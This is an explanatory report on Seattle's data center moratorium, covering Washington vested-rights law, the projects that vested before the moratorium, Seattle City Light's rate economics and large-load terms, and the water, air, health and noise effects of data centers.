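At least one developer has proposed a data center small enough to avoid the moratorium. In June, Colossus Data Center Advisors applied to put it in Starbucks Center, the coffee company's headquarters in SoDo. The project would convert about 45,600 square feet of commercial space in two of the buildings and put power and cooling equipment on about 29 parking spaces, according to Connect CRE, a real estate news service.

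The developers may never build the data center proposed for Starbucks' Seattle headquarters. The building's owners called the filing a feasibility study and said they had not secured a tenant, according to *20MW Data Center Proposed for Starbucks’ Seattle HQ in Washington* (Oladimeji, 2026).

A data center just under 20 MVA would be small compared with the five proposals, but it could use about 15 times as much power as the average existing data center in the area. The council did not limit how many a company could build or explain when neighboring buildings with the same owner count as one facility. A developer could therefore try to divide a 38 MVA project into two 19 MVA buildings. SDCI might refuse to treat them as separate facilities, but the ordinance contains no test for deciding.

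A 19 MVA building avoids the moratorium, but City Light still charges it the higher rates, which makes building at that size less attractive.

### When does a project escape new rules?

In most US states, a developer is protected from zoning changes only after getting a permit and, usually, spending substantial money in reliance on it. Washington protects developers earlier. In *Hull v. Hunt* (1958), the state supreme court held that a builder's right to build under the existing zoning rules vests when the builder applies for a building permit, provided the city later issues it. The court wanted a practical rule that did not require working out how much each builder had spent.

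The legislature put the rule into statute in 1987. Under RCW 19.27.095, a city must judge a valid and fully complete building permit application by the zoning and land use rules in force on the day it was filed.

Large projects in Seattle also need a master use permit, which covers matters such as a building's use and environmental effects and often comes before the building permit. In *Erickson & Associates v. McLerran* (1994), the state supreme court held that applying for a master use permit was not enough to vest a project. The court upheld a Seattle rule that a project vested when the developer filed a complete building permit application or when the city issued the master use permit, whichever came first.

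In a later case, *Potala Village Kirkland v. City of Kirkland* (2014), a developer had filed a complete application for a shoreline permit but had not applied for a building permit when Kirkland, a Seattle suburb, adopted a moratorium. The state court of appeals held that the project had not vested.

These cases set the minimum protection that cities must give. A city can let projects vest earlier, and Seattle has done so for some projects that go through design review.

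State law lets cities adopt a moratorium without a hearing partly because of this rule, since announcing a hearing on new restrictions gives developers time to file under the old ones. Seattle waived the hearing but still gave plenty of warning, because councilmembers announced the bill 42 days before it took effect. On 29 April, Miller (2026) pointed out in *$220M data-center plan emerges in Duwamish area* that filing early could be a way to avoid a moratorium. In May, the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) discussed Seattle's possible moratorium as part of a national wave that was changing how projects get permits.

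### Digital Realty's project at 301 Virginia Street

Digital Realty filed its plans on 29 May, 13 days before the moratorium took effect. The company, a real estate trust with more than 300 data centers worldwide, wants to tear down a former Bed Bath & Beyond store at 301 Virginia Street in downtown Seattle. The building now houses Cannonball Arts, an art gallery and music venue. GeekWire reported that the replacement would have six stories, with a data center on four floors and a laboratory, offices and shops in the rest. When City Light named companies behind the five proposals in April, Digital Realty was not among them.

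In early June it was unclear whether the moratorium would apply to the project. An SDCI spokesperson said the project could go ahead if all its paperwork and permits were in place in time, according to KIRO 7's *Data center planned for downtown Seattle in spite of looming moratorium*. That test is stricter than state law, which requires a complete application but not a permit. KIRO 7 was paraphrasing, so the spokesperson may have been more precise.

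The moratorium had not stopped the project by October. Krieg (2026), in *Seattle’s Historic Moratorium Didn’t Stop This Data Center*, reported that the project was large enough to be covered but could continue because it had entered the permit process before the moratorium. Digital Realty had publicly mentioned only a master use permit application, which would not have been enough under the 1994 case. The company had probably either filed a complete building permit application by 11 June or qualified for one of the city's earlier vesting dates.

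Digital Realty says that the building would be "a highly connected, network-dense facility, not an AI data center", and that it would serve hundreds of businesses and support critical services. The location makes this plausible. Digital Realty already runs a colocation data center in the Westin Building a few blocks away, and businesses that want fast connections to many networks have good reason to put equipment nearby. A company that only wanted computing power to train AI models would have less reason to pay for land in downtown Seattle.

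But the permits describe the new building as a colocation data center too, so customers would bring their own computers and could use some of them for AI. Digital Realty's description also didn't affect whether the moratorium applied, because the ordinance's definition of a data center does not mention AI. When the company gave this description, it told reporters it was still working out how much power the project would need.

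### The nine-story project in SoDo

Krieg reported that a nine-story data center in SoDo had also entered the permit process in time. It is probably a larger version of the four-story plan for 3625 First Avenue South that became public in late April. That plan was for three buildings with a total floor area of 266,000 to 320,000 square feet, on 4.6 acres owned by the investment firm Carlyle Group. *Duwamish area data center plan doubles in size* (Miller, 2026) reported on 22 June that the proposal had nearly doubled in size.

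That story came out 11 days after the moratorium took effect, so the timing of the change could matter. If the developer filed the larger plan before 11 June, the whole project could have vested. If the developer enlarged it after that date, opponents could argue that it had become a new project and should fall under the moratorium.

Krieg, citing The Seattle Times, wrote that the two projects would together add nearly 100 MW to the city's peak demand. That is about 5% of that peak, which is up to 2,000 MW, and more than a quarter of the 369 MW that prompted the campaign for a moratorium. If both projects are above the 20 MVA threshold, each would use between about 20 and 80 MW.

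Vesting will probably protect both projects from the permanent zoning rules as well as from the moratorium. It does not guarantee that the city will approve them. It also covers land use rules but not electricity rates, so City Light's terms for large data centers should still apply to any new service requested for either project.

### Where the permits stand

The city invited the public to comment remotely on the Virginia Street project in October. Krieg gave the date as "Tuesday Oct. 17", but 17 October was a Saturday. The session was almost certainly on Tuesday 20 October, because the article came out that day and said people would testify on Tuesday at 5 p.m.

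350 Seattle urged people to take part, arguing that there was still time to stop the project, slow it or reduce its harm. SDCI had to decide whether the project needed more environmental review. In a notice about an unrelated project, SDCI (2025) described the possible outcomes of such a comment period. If the department does not expect significant environmental harm, it may issue a "determination of nonsignificance", which opponents can appeal. If it finds significant effects, it begins a fuller study. It can also require the developer to reduce particular effects.

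The Virginia Street project was therefore still under review in late October. Krieg wrote only that the SoDo project could continue, which suggests it was also still in the permit process. The Starbucks Center proposal was at the feasibility stage when the owners last described it in June.

More environmental review would not subject the Virginia Street project to the moratorium, because a vested project keeps its vesting date however long the review takes. A delay could still disrupt the company's schedule. Oladimeji (2026) reported in *Digital Realty Plans New Data Center in Seattle, Washington* that demolition and construction were due to begin in 2027.

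## Would new data centers raise Seattle's electricity bills?

Under Seattle's old electricity rates, one large data center would probably have changed other customers' bills only slightly, and might have lowered them. Five at once could have cost households several dollars a month. In July 2026 the city council adopted terms that put most of that risk on the data centers. Households still face two increases of about $10 a month, but those have little to do with data centers.

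The five April proposals total 369 MW, which is a third of City Light's average load of about 1,100 MW and a little under a fifth of its peak of about 2,000 MW.

If the five data centers ran at 90% of their maximum, they would use 332 MW on average. Seattle City Light's *2027-2032 Strategic Plan Financial Forecast* (2026) includes enough new wind, solar and battery storage to supply about 276 MW on average by 2032. The five data centers would therefore have needed more new power than the utility planned to add for all its customers.

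### How one customer changes everyone else's bill

City Light doesn't make a profit, so it sets rates to recover its costs. It calculates its average rate by dividing the revenue it needs by the electricity it sells. For 2027 that is $1,319 million divided by 8,998 million kilowatt-hours (kWh), or 14.7 cents per kWh.

A new data center raises both numbers. What matters to everyone else is the difference between two amounts:

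extra cost to other customers = cost of serving the data center − what the data center pays.

Serving a data center can cost more than the data center pays, for two main reasons. The first is the price of power. City Light gets much of its electricity from its own dams. According to its *Strategic Plan 2027-2032*, it has historically bought 45–50% of its power from the Bonneville Power Administration, a federal agency that sells hydropower. Both sources are cheap but limited, so a large new customer forces the utility to buy more expensive power. If that customer pays a rate based on the old, cheaper mix, other customers make up the difference.

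The other reason is the cost of new equipment. City Light might build a substation for a data center and borrow the money over 30 years. If the data center closes after eight years, the remaining customers still have to pay off the rest of the debt.

A new customer can also lower other people's bills. City Light has to replace old cables and pay its staff whether or not a data center arrives, and a data center that pays more than it costs to serve helps cover those fixed costs. Data centers are well suited to this because they run day and night. A data center averaging 90% of its peak demand buys about 7,900 megawatt-hours (MWh) a year for each megawatt of that peak, compared with about 4,800 for City Light's customers as a whole.

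LeBel, Eberle and Griffin of the Regulatory Assistance Project, which advises on energy regulation, wrote that growth hurts existing customers when new power is expensive, when the rates for growing customers are low, or when the new demand is speculative and could disappear quickly. They added that unexpected growth can cause problems before anyone builds anything, because expensive power plants run more often and reliability gets worse.

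### What would a 100 MW data center have cost other customers?

City Light's own figures allow a rough estimate of what would have happened under the old rates. Assume a 100 MW data center that runs at 90% of its maximum:

100 MW × 0.9 × 8,760 hours = 788,400 MWh a year.

City Light's planning assumes that new power will cost $239 million a year for 276 average megawatts, or about $99 per MWh. At that price, power for this data center would cost $77.9 million a year. The utility also describes the 276 megawatts as "nameplate capacity", which would mean less energy and a higher price per MWh, but an average of 276 fits better with its statement that at least 18% of its power will come from new resources by 2032.

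According to Seattle City Light, customers with a demand of 10,000 kilowatts or more normally pay its High Demand rate. The utility's *City Light Review Panel Meeting* (2026) lists proposed 2027 rates of 12.04 cents per kWh in peak hours and 6.02 cents at other times, plus a monthly charge of $5.70 per kilowatt of peak-hour demand. If peak hours cover 16 hours a day, six days a week, the data center would pay about $81.6 million a year. City and state taxes would take almost 10% of that, leaving $73.5 million.

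The shortfall is $4.4 million, or 0.05 cents per kWh when spread over City Light's yearly sales. That is 31 cents a month for a home that uses 634 kWh, City Light's example of a house without electric heating.

The result depends heavily on the price of new power, so the table also includes two assumed prices.

| Price of new power | Extra cost to others, one 100 MW data center | Typical home, per month | Typical home if all 369 MW were built |
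|---|---|---|---|
| $70 per MWh (assumed) | −$18 million a year | −$1.29 | −$4.76 |
| $99 per MWh (City Light's planning figure) | $4.4 million a year | $0.31 | $1.15 |
| $150 per MWh (assumed) | $45 million a year | $3.15 | $11.64 |

The higher prices are more likely for all five data centers than for one, because City Light would have to more than double its planned purchases. Wind and solar power also vary with the weather, while a data center needs electricity all the time. The $99 includes some battery storage, but the utility might need more backup than that.

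A more pessimistic method counts only the part of the old rate that pays for purchased power. City Light puts this at $28 per MWh for 2027, after subtracting its income from power sales. That is $71 less than the $99 per MWh, so the data center would cost other customers $56 million a year, or $3.94 a month for the typical home. This estimate is probably too high for a data center that pays for its own grid connection. It assumes that the rest of the data center's bill would cover only new costs the data center causes, but much of it would go toward dams, cables and staff that City Light pays for anyway.

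The 31 cents could also be too high, because it compares a planning figure for 2032, the $99, with the High Demand rate for 2027. City Light expects its average rate to rise by 57% between those years. If the High Demand rate rose equally fast and new power still cost $99, by 2032 the data center would pay far more than City Light spent on its power, and the typical home would save about $2.50 a month. Seattle could have lost a little money on a large data center at first and gained from it later, if the data center stayed and the utility could buy enough power at its planning price.

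A data center can lower a utility's average rate while other customers pay more. In the $99 example for 2027, the data center would buy a huge amount of electricity at a below-average price, which would lower City Light's average rate from 14.7 to about 14.4 cents per kWh, but every other customer would pay slightly more. A study's finding that average prices fell in places with many data centers therefore doesn't show that households there benefited.

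### What if the data center leaves?

These estimates leave out the cost of equipment that a departing customer no longer needs. As an example of how much such equipment can cost, West Seattle Blog (2025) reported in December that City Light needed to build a substation on Harbor Island for around half a billion dollars, partly because the Port of Seattle is switching ships and trucks to electricity. The blog's report, which came four months before The Seattle Times' story started the campaign against new data centers, also mentioned that the utility had seen proposals for at least five of them.

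Suppose City Light built a $500 million substation for a data center that then closed. The debt would cost about $32.5 million a year on the terms the utility assumes for its bonds, 30 years at 5% interest. That is $2.29 a month for the typical home, compared with 31 cents in the power example, and it could continue for decades.

A data center company can abandon its plans more easily than a port or a university can. The New Mexico Public Regulation Commission's *Large Load Policy & Technical Analysis Survey* (2026) quotes the energy research group RMI as saying that data center growth has "perhaps the highest forecast uncertainty of any relevant large end use today". Two of Seattle's five proposals disappeared within weeks, and FOX 13 Seattle's *Who pays for AI?* reported that none of the companies had formally committed or submitted a service request.

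### The terms City Light adopted in July

The council approved City Light's new policy as part of its rate ordinance, about a week after residents testified at the July hearing. The policy took effect immediately and applies throughout the utility's territory to data centers that request 10 MVA or more of new or expanded service.

City Light puts these data centers in their own rate class and bases their rates on marginal cost, the cost of the additional power and delivery each one needs, instead of the average cost of the whole system. The utility says these rates are higher than what other customers pay, but its explanation of the policy doesn't include a price per kWh. If the $99 planning price and the example above are about right, the power and taxes alone would cost roughly $110 per MWh, compared with about $103 under the ordinary High Demand rate.

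The customer must also sign a service agreement. In the version City Light presented to the mayor's staff in April, the data center pays upfront for all new infrastructure and is responsible for all costs during the term, while City Light finds the power and transmission. The Registry's *Five Large-Scale Data Centers Proposed in Seattle With Combined 369 MW Demand* had described a tougher arrangement, in which data centers would have to find their own power. Under the arrangement the city adopted, City Light could still be bound by a long power contract after its customer was gone.

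Data centers must also wait in a queue for the power and grid work they need. This protects other customers from the problem LeBel and colleagues described, where demand arrives before the supply to meet it.

Finally, Seattle City Light requires these data centers to invest in conservation and to use less energy when demand peaks. That could save a lot of money, because the utility has to build for the peak but earns most of its revenue by charging for each kWh. It expects its winter peak to grow by 19% over the next ten years, compared with 13% for average load. The policy summary doesn't give the size of the required cuts or how many hours a year they could last.

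Seattle's threshold is fairly strict by national standards. As of November 2025, 40% of the large-customer tariffs that US regulators had approved applied only to loads above 20 MW, as did 79% of those awaiting approval, according to *Emerging Trends in Data Center Tariffs and Rate Design Across the U.S* (2026).

### Do data centers now pay their own way?

As written, City Light's terms meet most of what residents asked for in July, except for renewable power, which City Light's summary doesn't require. Councilmember Eddie Lin said renewable power should meet new data centers' electricity demand "so the data centers pay their own way" (KIRO 7, 2026).

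Seattle's choice of marginal-cost pricing protects residents from paying for new data centers, but it also limits what they can gain. *Large Loads Interconnection Tariff Designs and State Actions* (2025), a presentation by the economics consultancy Brattle, explains that charging a new customer its marginal cost ensures that other customers don't pay for it. Charging the new customer the average cost of the existing system benefits other customers if new power is cheaper than that average.

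Charging data centers only their marginal cost makes sense while new power is expensive compared with ordinary rates. But if City Light's rates rise as fast as it expects, the ordinary High Demand rate could reach about $160 per MWh by 2032. A data center charged only its marginal cost might then pay less than a steel mill. To keep its promise that data centers pay higher rates than other customers, City Light would have to also charge them for some of its fixed costs.

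One remaining risk is that a data center asking for just under 10 MVA pays ordinary rates. It still has to follow City Light's rules on charging for new connections, which Seattle City Light's *Service Installations* (2026) updated in May. If the area's 30 existing data centers all asked for that much, the extra power would cost a typical home about $1 a month, using the same method and prices as in the 31-cent example, but growth on that scale is unlikely.

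Existing data centers can also use more electricity without requesting new service. The 18 in the Tukwila industrial park appear to have substantial unused capacity. If their electrical connections are already large enough, they could add computers and keep paying the ordinary rate.

The service agreement protects other customers only if the company that signs it can pay. City Light's explanation of the policy doesn't state how long the contracts last or whether customers must provide collateral (money or a guarantee that the utility could claim if they went bankrupt). Large-customer tariffs elsewhere commonly include collateral and termination terms. Upfront payment removes most of the risk for a new substation, but not for a 20-year power purchase.

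Tacoma Power, the public utility in the next large city to the south, has dealt with part of this problem. Its *Schedule VLL* (2025), which covers customers using 10 average megawatts or more, lets the utility buy power from an independent producer on a customer's behalf. If that contract ends, Tacoma Power can find another supply and change the customer's terms to reflect the new price. Seattle could put the same clause in its own service agreements.

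Large data centers might also make other customers wait longer for a connection, which wouldn't appear on a bill. City Light's Andy Strong told The Spokesman-Review in April that the utility has "only so many engineers" and project managers, and that large data centers would affect their work. Other customers might face delays even if a data center paid for every hour of an engineer's time.

### Why rates are rising by 9.5% anyway

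City Light's average rate will rise by 9.5% in 2027 and another 9.5% in 2028. KIRO 7's *Council approves 9.5% Seattle City Light rate hikes* (2026) reported that an average customer will pay about $10 more a month after the first increase and $20 more after both. City Light expects increases of 7–11% in each of the following four years.

Lin stressed that Seattle's data centers did not cause the increases. In a post about the council's vote, Seattle City Light attributed them to inflation, aging equipment and growing demand from electric vehicles and electric heating, and didn't mention data centers. But in its strategic plan, the utility wrote that load growth from vehicles, buildings and "new energy users like data centers" was driving up the cost of power. It named data centers and electric transportation as the main sources of growth through 2035.

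The utility's financial forecast mostly supports Lin, at least for the first two increases. City Light needs about $250 million more revenue in 2028 than in 2026, for these reasons:

| Reason | Extra revenue needed in 2028 |
|---|---|
| Operations, maintenance and new programs | $78 million |
| Power costs, after income from power sales | $76 million |
| Construction, debt and cash reserves | $64 million |
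| Taxes and other items | $31 million |

New wind, solar and storage account for only $16 million of the power costs. Even if City Light were buying all of it for data centers, that spending would explain about 6% of the increase. The utility also expects to sell almost exactly as much electricity to its large and high-demand customers in 2028 as in 2026, so it can't be counting on a surge from new data centers.

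Under its previous plan, Seattle City Light expected to need $1,379 million in 2028 (*2025-2030 Strategic Plan Update Financial Forecast*). It now expects to need $1,453 million, even though it has slightly lowered its forecast of near-term sales growth, so rising costs must be the main reason for the increase. Wire and cable prices, for example, rose by 93% between 2020 and 2025.

Data centers could affect bills more after 2028. City Light expects to spend $241 million on new power resources in 2032, compared with $9 million in 2026, and some of that growth is for data centers. The utility hasn't put a dollar figure on their share. Seattle City Light's *Strategic Investments for Long-Term Reliability* (December 2025) also listed data centers, the University of Washington and the heating company Centrio among the large customers that required investment in transmission. But the utility's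 rate forecast can't include close to the full 369 MW, because the five data centers would need about 2,900 million kWh a year at 90% use, and City Light expects its total annual sales to grow by only 549 million kWh between 2026 and 2032.

The new bills partly support residents' suspicion that data centers get a better deal. In City Light's example, an existing downtown data center pays about $250,000 a month and faces an increase of 5.7% in 2027. A small apartment without electric heating faces an increase of 16%, from $39 to $46 a month.

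City Light says that costs in the downtown network are growing more slowly and that network customers still pay a premium. The apartment's bill rises quickly because the utility is increasing its fixed monthly charge from $12 to $16.78 to cover expenses such as metering and billing. These are reasonable ways to divide costs, and they don't show that apartments are subsidizing data centers. Staff told the utility's customer review panel that they did not believe any such subsidy existed, apart from the low-income discount.

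Some people distrust the panel. Its nine members include a general manager at Sabey, the company behind one of the five proposals, as well as employees of Amazon and Microsoft. At its April meeting, six of the nine people who gave public comments objected to Sabey's seat. But the panel only advises the city, and at the same meeting one member pressed City Light on whether residents were subsidizing large customers.

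### What has happened to bills elsewhere?

Research from other places is mixed on whether data centers raise other customers' bills. The energy consultancy E3 (2025) compared what Amazon's data centers paid utilities with the marginal cost of serving them. It found that a typical 100 MW data center brought in $3.4 million more than it cost to serve. In Seattle, a surplus of that size would save the typical home about 24 cents a month.

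That is close in size to the 31-cent loss in the Seattle example, which suggests that a single data center paying ordinary rates has only a small effect either way. E3's finding applies to individual data centers and to one wealthy company that is likely to pay its bills. It is weaker evidence about what happens when many data centers arrive at once and compete for the same power.

Pacific Gas and Electric (PG&E), a large private utility in California, expects a bigger benefit. According to CloudHQ, a data center developer with an interest in the claim, PG&E has said that every additional 1,000 MW of data center demand may reduce its customers' monthly bills by 1–2%. Seattle probably couldn't match that projection. California's electricity rates are among the highest in the country, so a new customer there can pay much more than it costs to supply its power. In Seattle, the ordinary rate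 for the largest customers is about the same as the cost of new power.

CloudHQ also cited figures from the Texas grid operator. Total transmission costs there rose between 2015 and 2024, but the inflation-adjusted cost per MWh stayed flat or fell as electricity use grew. The figures fit the idea that new customers share fixed costs, but they don't show how much of the growth came from data centers or whether households got their share of the savings.

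Burgess (2026) argued in *Data centers could lower your electricity bill. Will utilities let them?* that rates should fall when sales grow faster than costs, but that some utilities combine old sales figures with new cost estimates to lock in higher rates. City Light has less reason to do this because it has no shareholders. Any surplus would stay with the utility and could pay for repairs or allow smaller rate increases.

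Reports of rising costs come mainly from the eastern United States. PJM, which runs the wholesale electricity market for a region that includes Virginia, pays power plants to be available when demand peaks. Compute Law Blog reports that the price of this capacity has risen above $300 per megawatt per day, and that the utility Dominion serves about 450 data centers in Virginia. At $300, the capacity for a home that draws 2 kW during the peak costs about $18 a month.

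In a market like this, data centers can raise other people's bills even if they pay for their own substations. When demand grows faster than supply, the price of capacity rises for everyone who needs it, including existing households. The price increase alone isn't enough to determine how much data centers contributed, because retiring power plants and slow construction can also raise prices. Virginia's regulators have nevertheless created a separate rate class for large customers, starting in 2027.

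Electricity prices have also been rising in the Northwest. Axios' *Seattle-area electricity rates are set to soar* reported that Ryan Hledik of the Brattle Group found inflation-adjusted prices in Washington and Oregon rose faster than the national average between 2019 and 2024. Electricity in Washington was still cheaper, at 10.13 cents per kWh compared with 12.94 nationally. Hledik found no single cause for the increases. Suspected causes included old equipment, wildfires, extreme weather, natural gas prices and state energy policies.

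Seattle is better protected than Virginia because its own dams and long-term contracts with Bonneville supply most of its power, so a jump in market prices doesn't raise the cost of all that electricity at once. City Light also sells surplus power, so in a normal year higher market prices can help its customers.

High wholesale prices raise City Light's costs in dry years, when it may have to buy power. In 2023, drought and high wholesale prices forced the utility to move $60 million of emergency cash into the reserve that protects customers from such swings. Electricity demand in the Northwest could grow by 30% over the next decade, partly because of data centers, and that growth would raise the price City Light pays when it has to buy power. Data centers built elsewhere in the region could therefore raise Seattle's bills even if the city never allowed another one.

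## What would large data centers do to water, air, noise and the climate?

Seattle residents have more reason to worry about the climate than about water. A large data center would use a small share of the city's water, but it could cause gas plants elsewhere in the West to burn more fuel, even though Seattle runs mostly on hydropower. The harm from diesel exhaust, noise and heat would be local and would depend on where a company builds and who lives nearby.

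### How much water would a 50 MW data center use?

Nearly all the electricity a data center uses turns into heat. An evaporative cooling system removes that heat by evaporating water, usually in a cooling tower, so the operator has to keep adding more. A closed-loop system circulates the same water between the computers and the cooling equipment, and fans can blow the heat into the outside air, much as a car's radiator does.

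The term "closed-loop" can mislead, because some buildings circulate water in a closed loop indoors but cool that loop with an evaporative tower, which loses water to evaporation. A developer's promise of closed-loop cooling means little unless it also covers the outdoor equipment.

DataBank, a colocation company in the Tukwila industrial park, told the South Seattle Emerald that it hasn't added any cooling water since its building opened in 2000. It says the site uses about 50,000 gallons a year, half as much as a family of four, for things like sinks and toilets. Burkhard Englert, who chairs the computer science department at Seattle University, told the newspaper that the company's account was consistent with a well-built closed-loop system. He also called its framing self-interested and said it would be an overstatement to imply that water use wasn't an issue for the industry as a whole.

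Engineers compare data centers by the liters of water they consume on site for each kWh their computers use. Consumed water doesn't return to its source, usually because it evaporates. *How Much Water Do Data Centers Use?* (Cooley and Shimabuku, 2026), a brief from the Pacific Institute, a water research organization, reports that the US average was about 0.36 liters per kWh in 2023, while AI data centers use about 1.8. The AI figure is close to the physical maximum for evaporative cooling. A liter of water absorbs about two-thirds of a kWh as it evaporates, so a building that shed all its heat this way would need roughly 1.5 liters per kWh, plus some for the heat from the cooling equipment.

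For an AI data center whose computers draw a steady 50 MW:

50,000 kW × 24 hours × 1.8 liters = 2.16 million liters, or about 571,000 gallons a day.

The table compares this with other kinds of cooling. Two rows scale down estimates by EPRI, an electricity research institute, that a 150 MW data center uses 970 million gallons of water a year with traditional water-cooled chillers and 69 million with liquid cooling and dry coolers. The last column assumes that Seattle Public Utilities (SPU), which supplies the city and many suburbs, delivers 120 million gallons on an average day, a round number close to its recent demand.

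| Type of cooling | Liters per kWh | Gallons a day at 50 MW | Share of SPU's supply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liquid cooling with dry coolers (EPRI) | about 0.2 | 63,000 | 0.05% |
| US average, 2023 | 0.36 | 114,000 | 0.1% |
| AI data centers | 1.8 | 571,000 | 0.5% |
| Water-cooled chillers (EPRI) | about 2.8 | 886,000 | 0.7% |

Even the most water-intensive of these would take less than 1% of the supply. If all five of the April proposals had gone ahead inside SPU's service area and used 1.8 liters of water per kWh, they would have needed about 4.2 million gallons a day, or 3.5% of the supply. That would be noticeable, but it probably wouldn't cause the city to run out of water.

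Average water use understates demand in summer. Cooley and Shimabuku report that a data center's use on its peak day can be 3 to 30 times its daily average, compared with less than 3 times for a hospital. The highest ratios are probably at sites that need almost no water in cool weather. A 50 MW site that uses water at the national average rate could use five times that amount on a hot day and still take only about 0.5% of the supply, but the pipes on its street would have to carry that peak.

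A single data center can need more water than a smaller water system can supply. *Small Bottle, Big Pipe* (2026), a study of data centers and public water systems, describes a company that asked for 6 million gallons a day in Newton County, Georgia. The county's water authority replied, "we just don't have the water."

Seattle's mild climate also helps. The Centeris data center in Puyallup, about 30 miles south of Seattle, uses air for cooling and turns to water only above a certain temperature, according to the Washington Data Center Workgroup's *Tax Revenue & Economic Development Subgroup Findings* (2025), which a state-convened group of officials, industry representatives and others adopted. But cooling without water usually takes more electricity, so a rule against evaporative cooling would save water while increasing demand on the grid.

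### A data center that uses as much water as a city of 50,000

Mayor Katie Wilson's 1 May statement, *Mayor Wilson identifies initial steps for action on data centers* (Seattle Mayor's Office, 2026), included a claim that a single data center consumes as much water as a city of 50,000 people. The mayor's office credited the claim to the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the technology industry, and presented it as background on data centers nationally.

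For data centers' water use, AI Now Institute's *The Problem of Data Centers* cites a 2022 web page from Sensorex, a company that sells water sensors. That page, *Data Center Water Usage Challenges*, says that data centers "can use upwards of 3-5 million gallons" a day, enough for a city of 30,000 to 50,000 people. AI Now's report gives only the top of that range.

The best available data suggest this is an extreme case. Cooley and Shimabuku collected figures for 65 data centers worldwide, most of them from Google's and Microsoft's own reports. The largest withdrew 3.9 million gallons a day, and the median was 121,000. The median data center withdraws as much water as a town of about 1,200 people would use at Sensorex's implied rate of 100 gallons per person a day.

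Of the 65 data centers, 91% withdrew more water than the average large office building, which used 18,000 gallons a day in a 2012 survey. Industry representatives have understated water use by claiming that most data centers use no more than a large office building. Data centers also consume about 74% of the water they withdraw, compared with an average of 12% for US public water supplies, so less of it returns to rivers. Because big technology companies run most of the 65, these data centers are probably larger than the colocation buildings common in Seattle.

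In June, Amazon said its data centers were seven times more water-efficient than the industry average, according to KIRO 7's *Amazon says its data centers are 7x more water-efficient than industry average* (2026). That doesn't establish how much water a large data center would use in total. If the claim refers to water per kWh, an Amazon data center that used seven times as much electricity as an average one would use the same amount of water.

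### Drought and the city's own water study

Washington's Department of Ecology declared a statewide drought emergency in April 2026, the same month residents learned of the five proposals. Sundberg reported that the state had declared droughts for at least some areas in seven of the past ten years. Drought makes peak water use more important, because evaporative cooling needs the most water in hot weather, when rivers are often low and residents are watering their gardens.

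The council told SPU to study best practices for data center water use, including cooling with non-potable water, and to propose rates that would protect other customers. SPU's analysis was due on 30 October, but the utility does not appear to have published it by early December. It may have sent the council a version that isn't public. Reclaimed wastewater would be the most useful option for SPU to examine, since cooling towers don't need drinking water. Three-quarters of the water withdrawn by the data centers Cooley and Shimabuku studied was fit to drink.

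State lawmakers are also discussing whether to require data centers to report their water and electricity use, according to Sundberg (2026), in *Ferguson Backs Data Center Regulations, Advocates Push Moratorium*. Without such a requirement, Seattle has to rely on companies' own claims.

### How much do backup generators pollute?

Data centers keep diesel generators on site in case the grid fails. Diesel exhaust contains nitrogen oxides and fine particles, which can worsen asthma and contribute to heart disease and early death. Operators have to test the generators regularly, often for 10 to 20 hours a year.

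Air permits typically limit how many tons of each pollutant a site may emit in a year, and data centers usually stay far below those limits. Virginia's data centers emitted about 7% of their permitted amounts in 2023, and some in Quincy, a town in central Washington with a cluster of data centers, have emitted 3–12%, according to *Health-Informed Computing* (Han, Wu and colleagues, 2024). These figures cover only emissions, and how much pollution neighbors breathe also depends on the wind and their distance from the site.

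Han and colleagues' figures for Virginia allow a rough estimate for Seattle. Permits there allowed about 13,000 tons of nitrogen oxides a year, and the researchers assumed that data centers emit 10% of that. Scaling by electricity use gives about 16 tons a year for a 50 MW data center, roughly as much as 6,500 cars emit. The generators would release this in one place within a few hours, rather than across a region over a year as cars do. Newer "Tier 4" generators have better exhaust treatment and would emit much less, but many data centers still install older "Tier 2" designs because they are cheaper and simpler.

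A long power outage would be worse. A Virginia state report that Han and colleagues cite found that a data center running on its generators could reach its annual emissions limit "within a few days." In Tukwila, an outage could start the generators of 18 neighboring data centers at the same time.

City Light's rule that large data centers must use less energy when demand peaks might lead them to run their generators more often, because they could switch to diesel instead of pausing some of their computing. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) lets data centers run backup generators for up to 50 hours a year for certain non-emergency purposes, including relieving the grid, if they meet its conditions. Unless City Light or the local air regulator forbids this, a rule that protects electricity customers could increase pollution for people living near the data centers.

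Data centers pollute most when they generate their main power on site. AI Now reports that xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, ran 35 gas turbines without pollution controls or adequate permits near a Memphis neighborhood. A November study, *Temporary gas turbines powering a US AI data center* (2026), linked turbines of this kind to a pollution hotspot that crossed state lines. The companies behind the Seattle proposals had instead asked City Light for grid power. But a developer facing a long wait for City Light power has a reason to consider turbines, so the city's permanent rules ought to cover them.

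### The 600,000 asthma cases and 1,300 deaths

The mayor's statement also warned that by 2030 dirty air from data centers could lead to 600,000 more asthma cases a year across the US and about 1,300 early deaths. These numbers come from Han and colleagues by way of AI Now, but their meaning changed in the retelling.

The study estimated 600,000 asthma flare-ups, not new diagnoses, so one person can account for several. Its figures are totals for all US data centers, not increases over today's level. By the same method, data centers contributed to about 430 deaths in 2023, so the increase is about 830 deaths, not 1,300.

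The current version of the study gives the estimates for 2028, not 2030. The later date may come from an earlier version, since AI Now cites the paper under a different title and Tech Policy Press' *Data Center Boom Risks Health of Already Vulnerable Communities* also gives 2030. The estimate assumes that data centers' electricity use more than triples from its 2023 level. In its low-growth case, the study estimates about 700 deaths.

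The researchers got these numbers by estimating emissions from generators and from the power plants that supply data centers, then entering them into COBRA, an EPA model that estimates how pollution spreads and how many people it harms. COBRA's baseline emissions reflect regulations as of May 2018. The researchers call their results a first-order approximation and warn against using them to support or oppose a particular project.

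Power plants account for 1,165 of the 1,262 deaths in the high-growth case, and backup generators for the other 97. Some of the worst-affected places are in West Virginia, where coal plants supply data centers in Virginia. For a sense of scale in Seattle, dividing the deaths by the electricity that data centers would use implies that a 50 MW data center running at full power on the average US grid contributes to about one death a year. If its power were completely clean and only its generators polluted, it would be about one death every 14 years.

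That second figure could be too low for Seattle, because more people live close to an urban data center than to a rural one. But the national numbers mainly measure the harm from coal and gas plants, so they are much too high as an estimate of the lung damage a data center running on hydropower would cause nearby.

### Noise

Data centers make constant noise from cooling fans and chillers, and much louder noise from generators, which run only for tests and outages. AI Now supports its claims about noise and health with a trade website and a paper subtitled "A Call for Empirical Research". That subtitle suggests that researchers have done little work on data center noise. The evidence that noise in general disturbs sleep and raises stress is better.

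When the South Seattle Emerald's reporter visited DataBank, the generators and water pumps were loud enough to make conversation difficult inside their walled yard. Outside the walls the noise was minimal, and the reporter heard no electrical hum from across the street. This shows that a solid wall can reduce the noise a lot, but it was one daytime visit to one fairly small site, and nobody took decibel readings.

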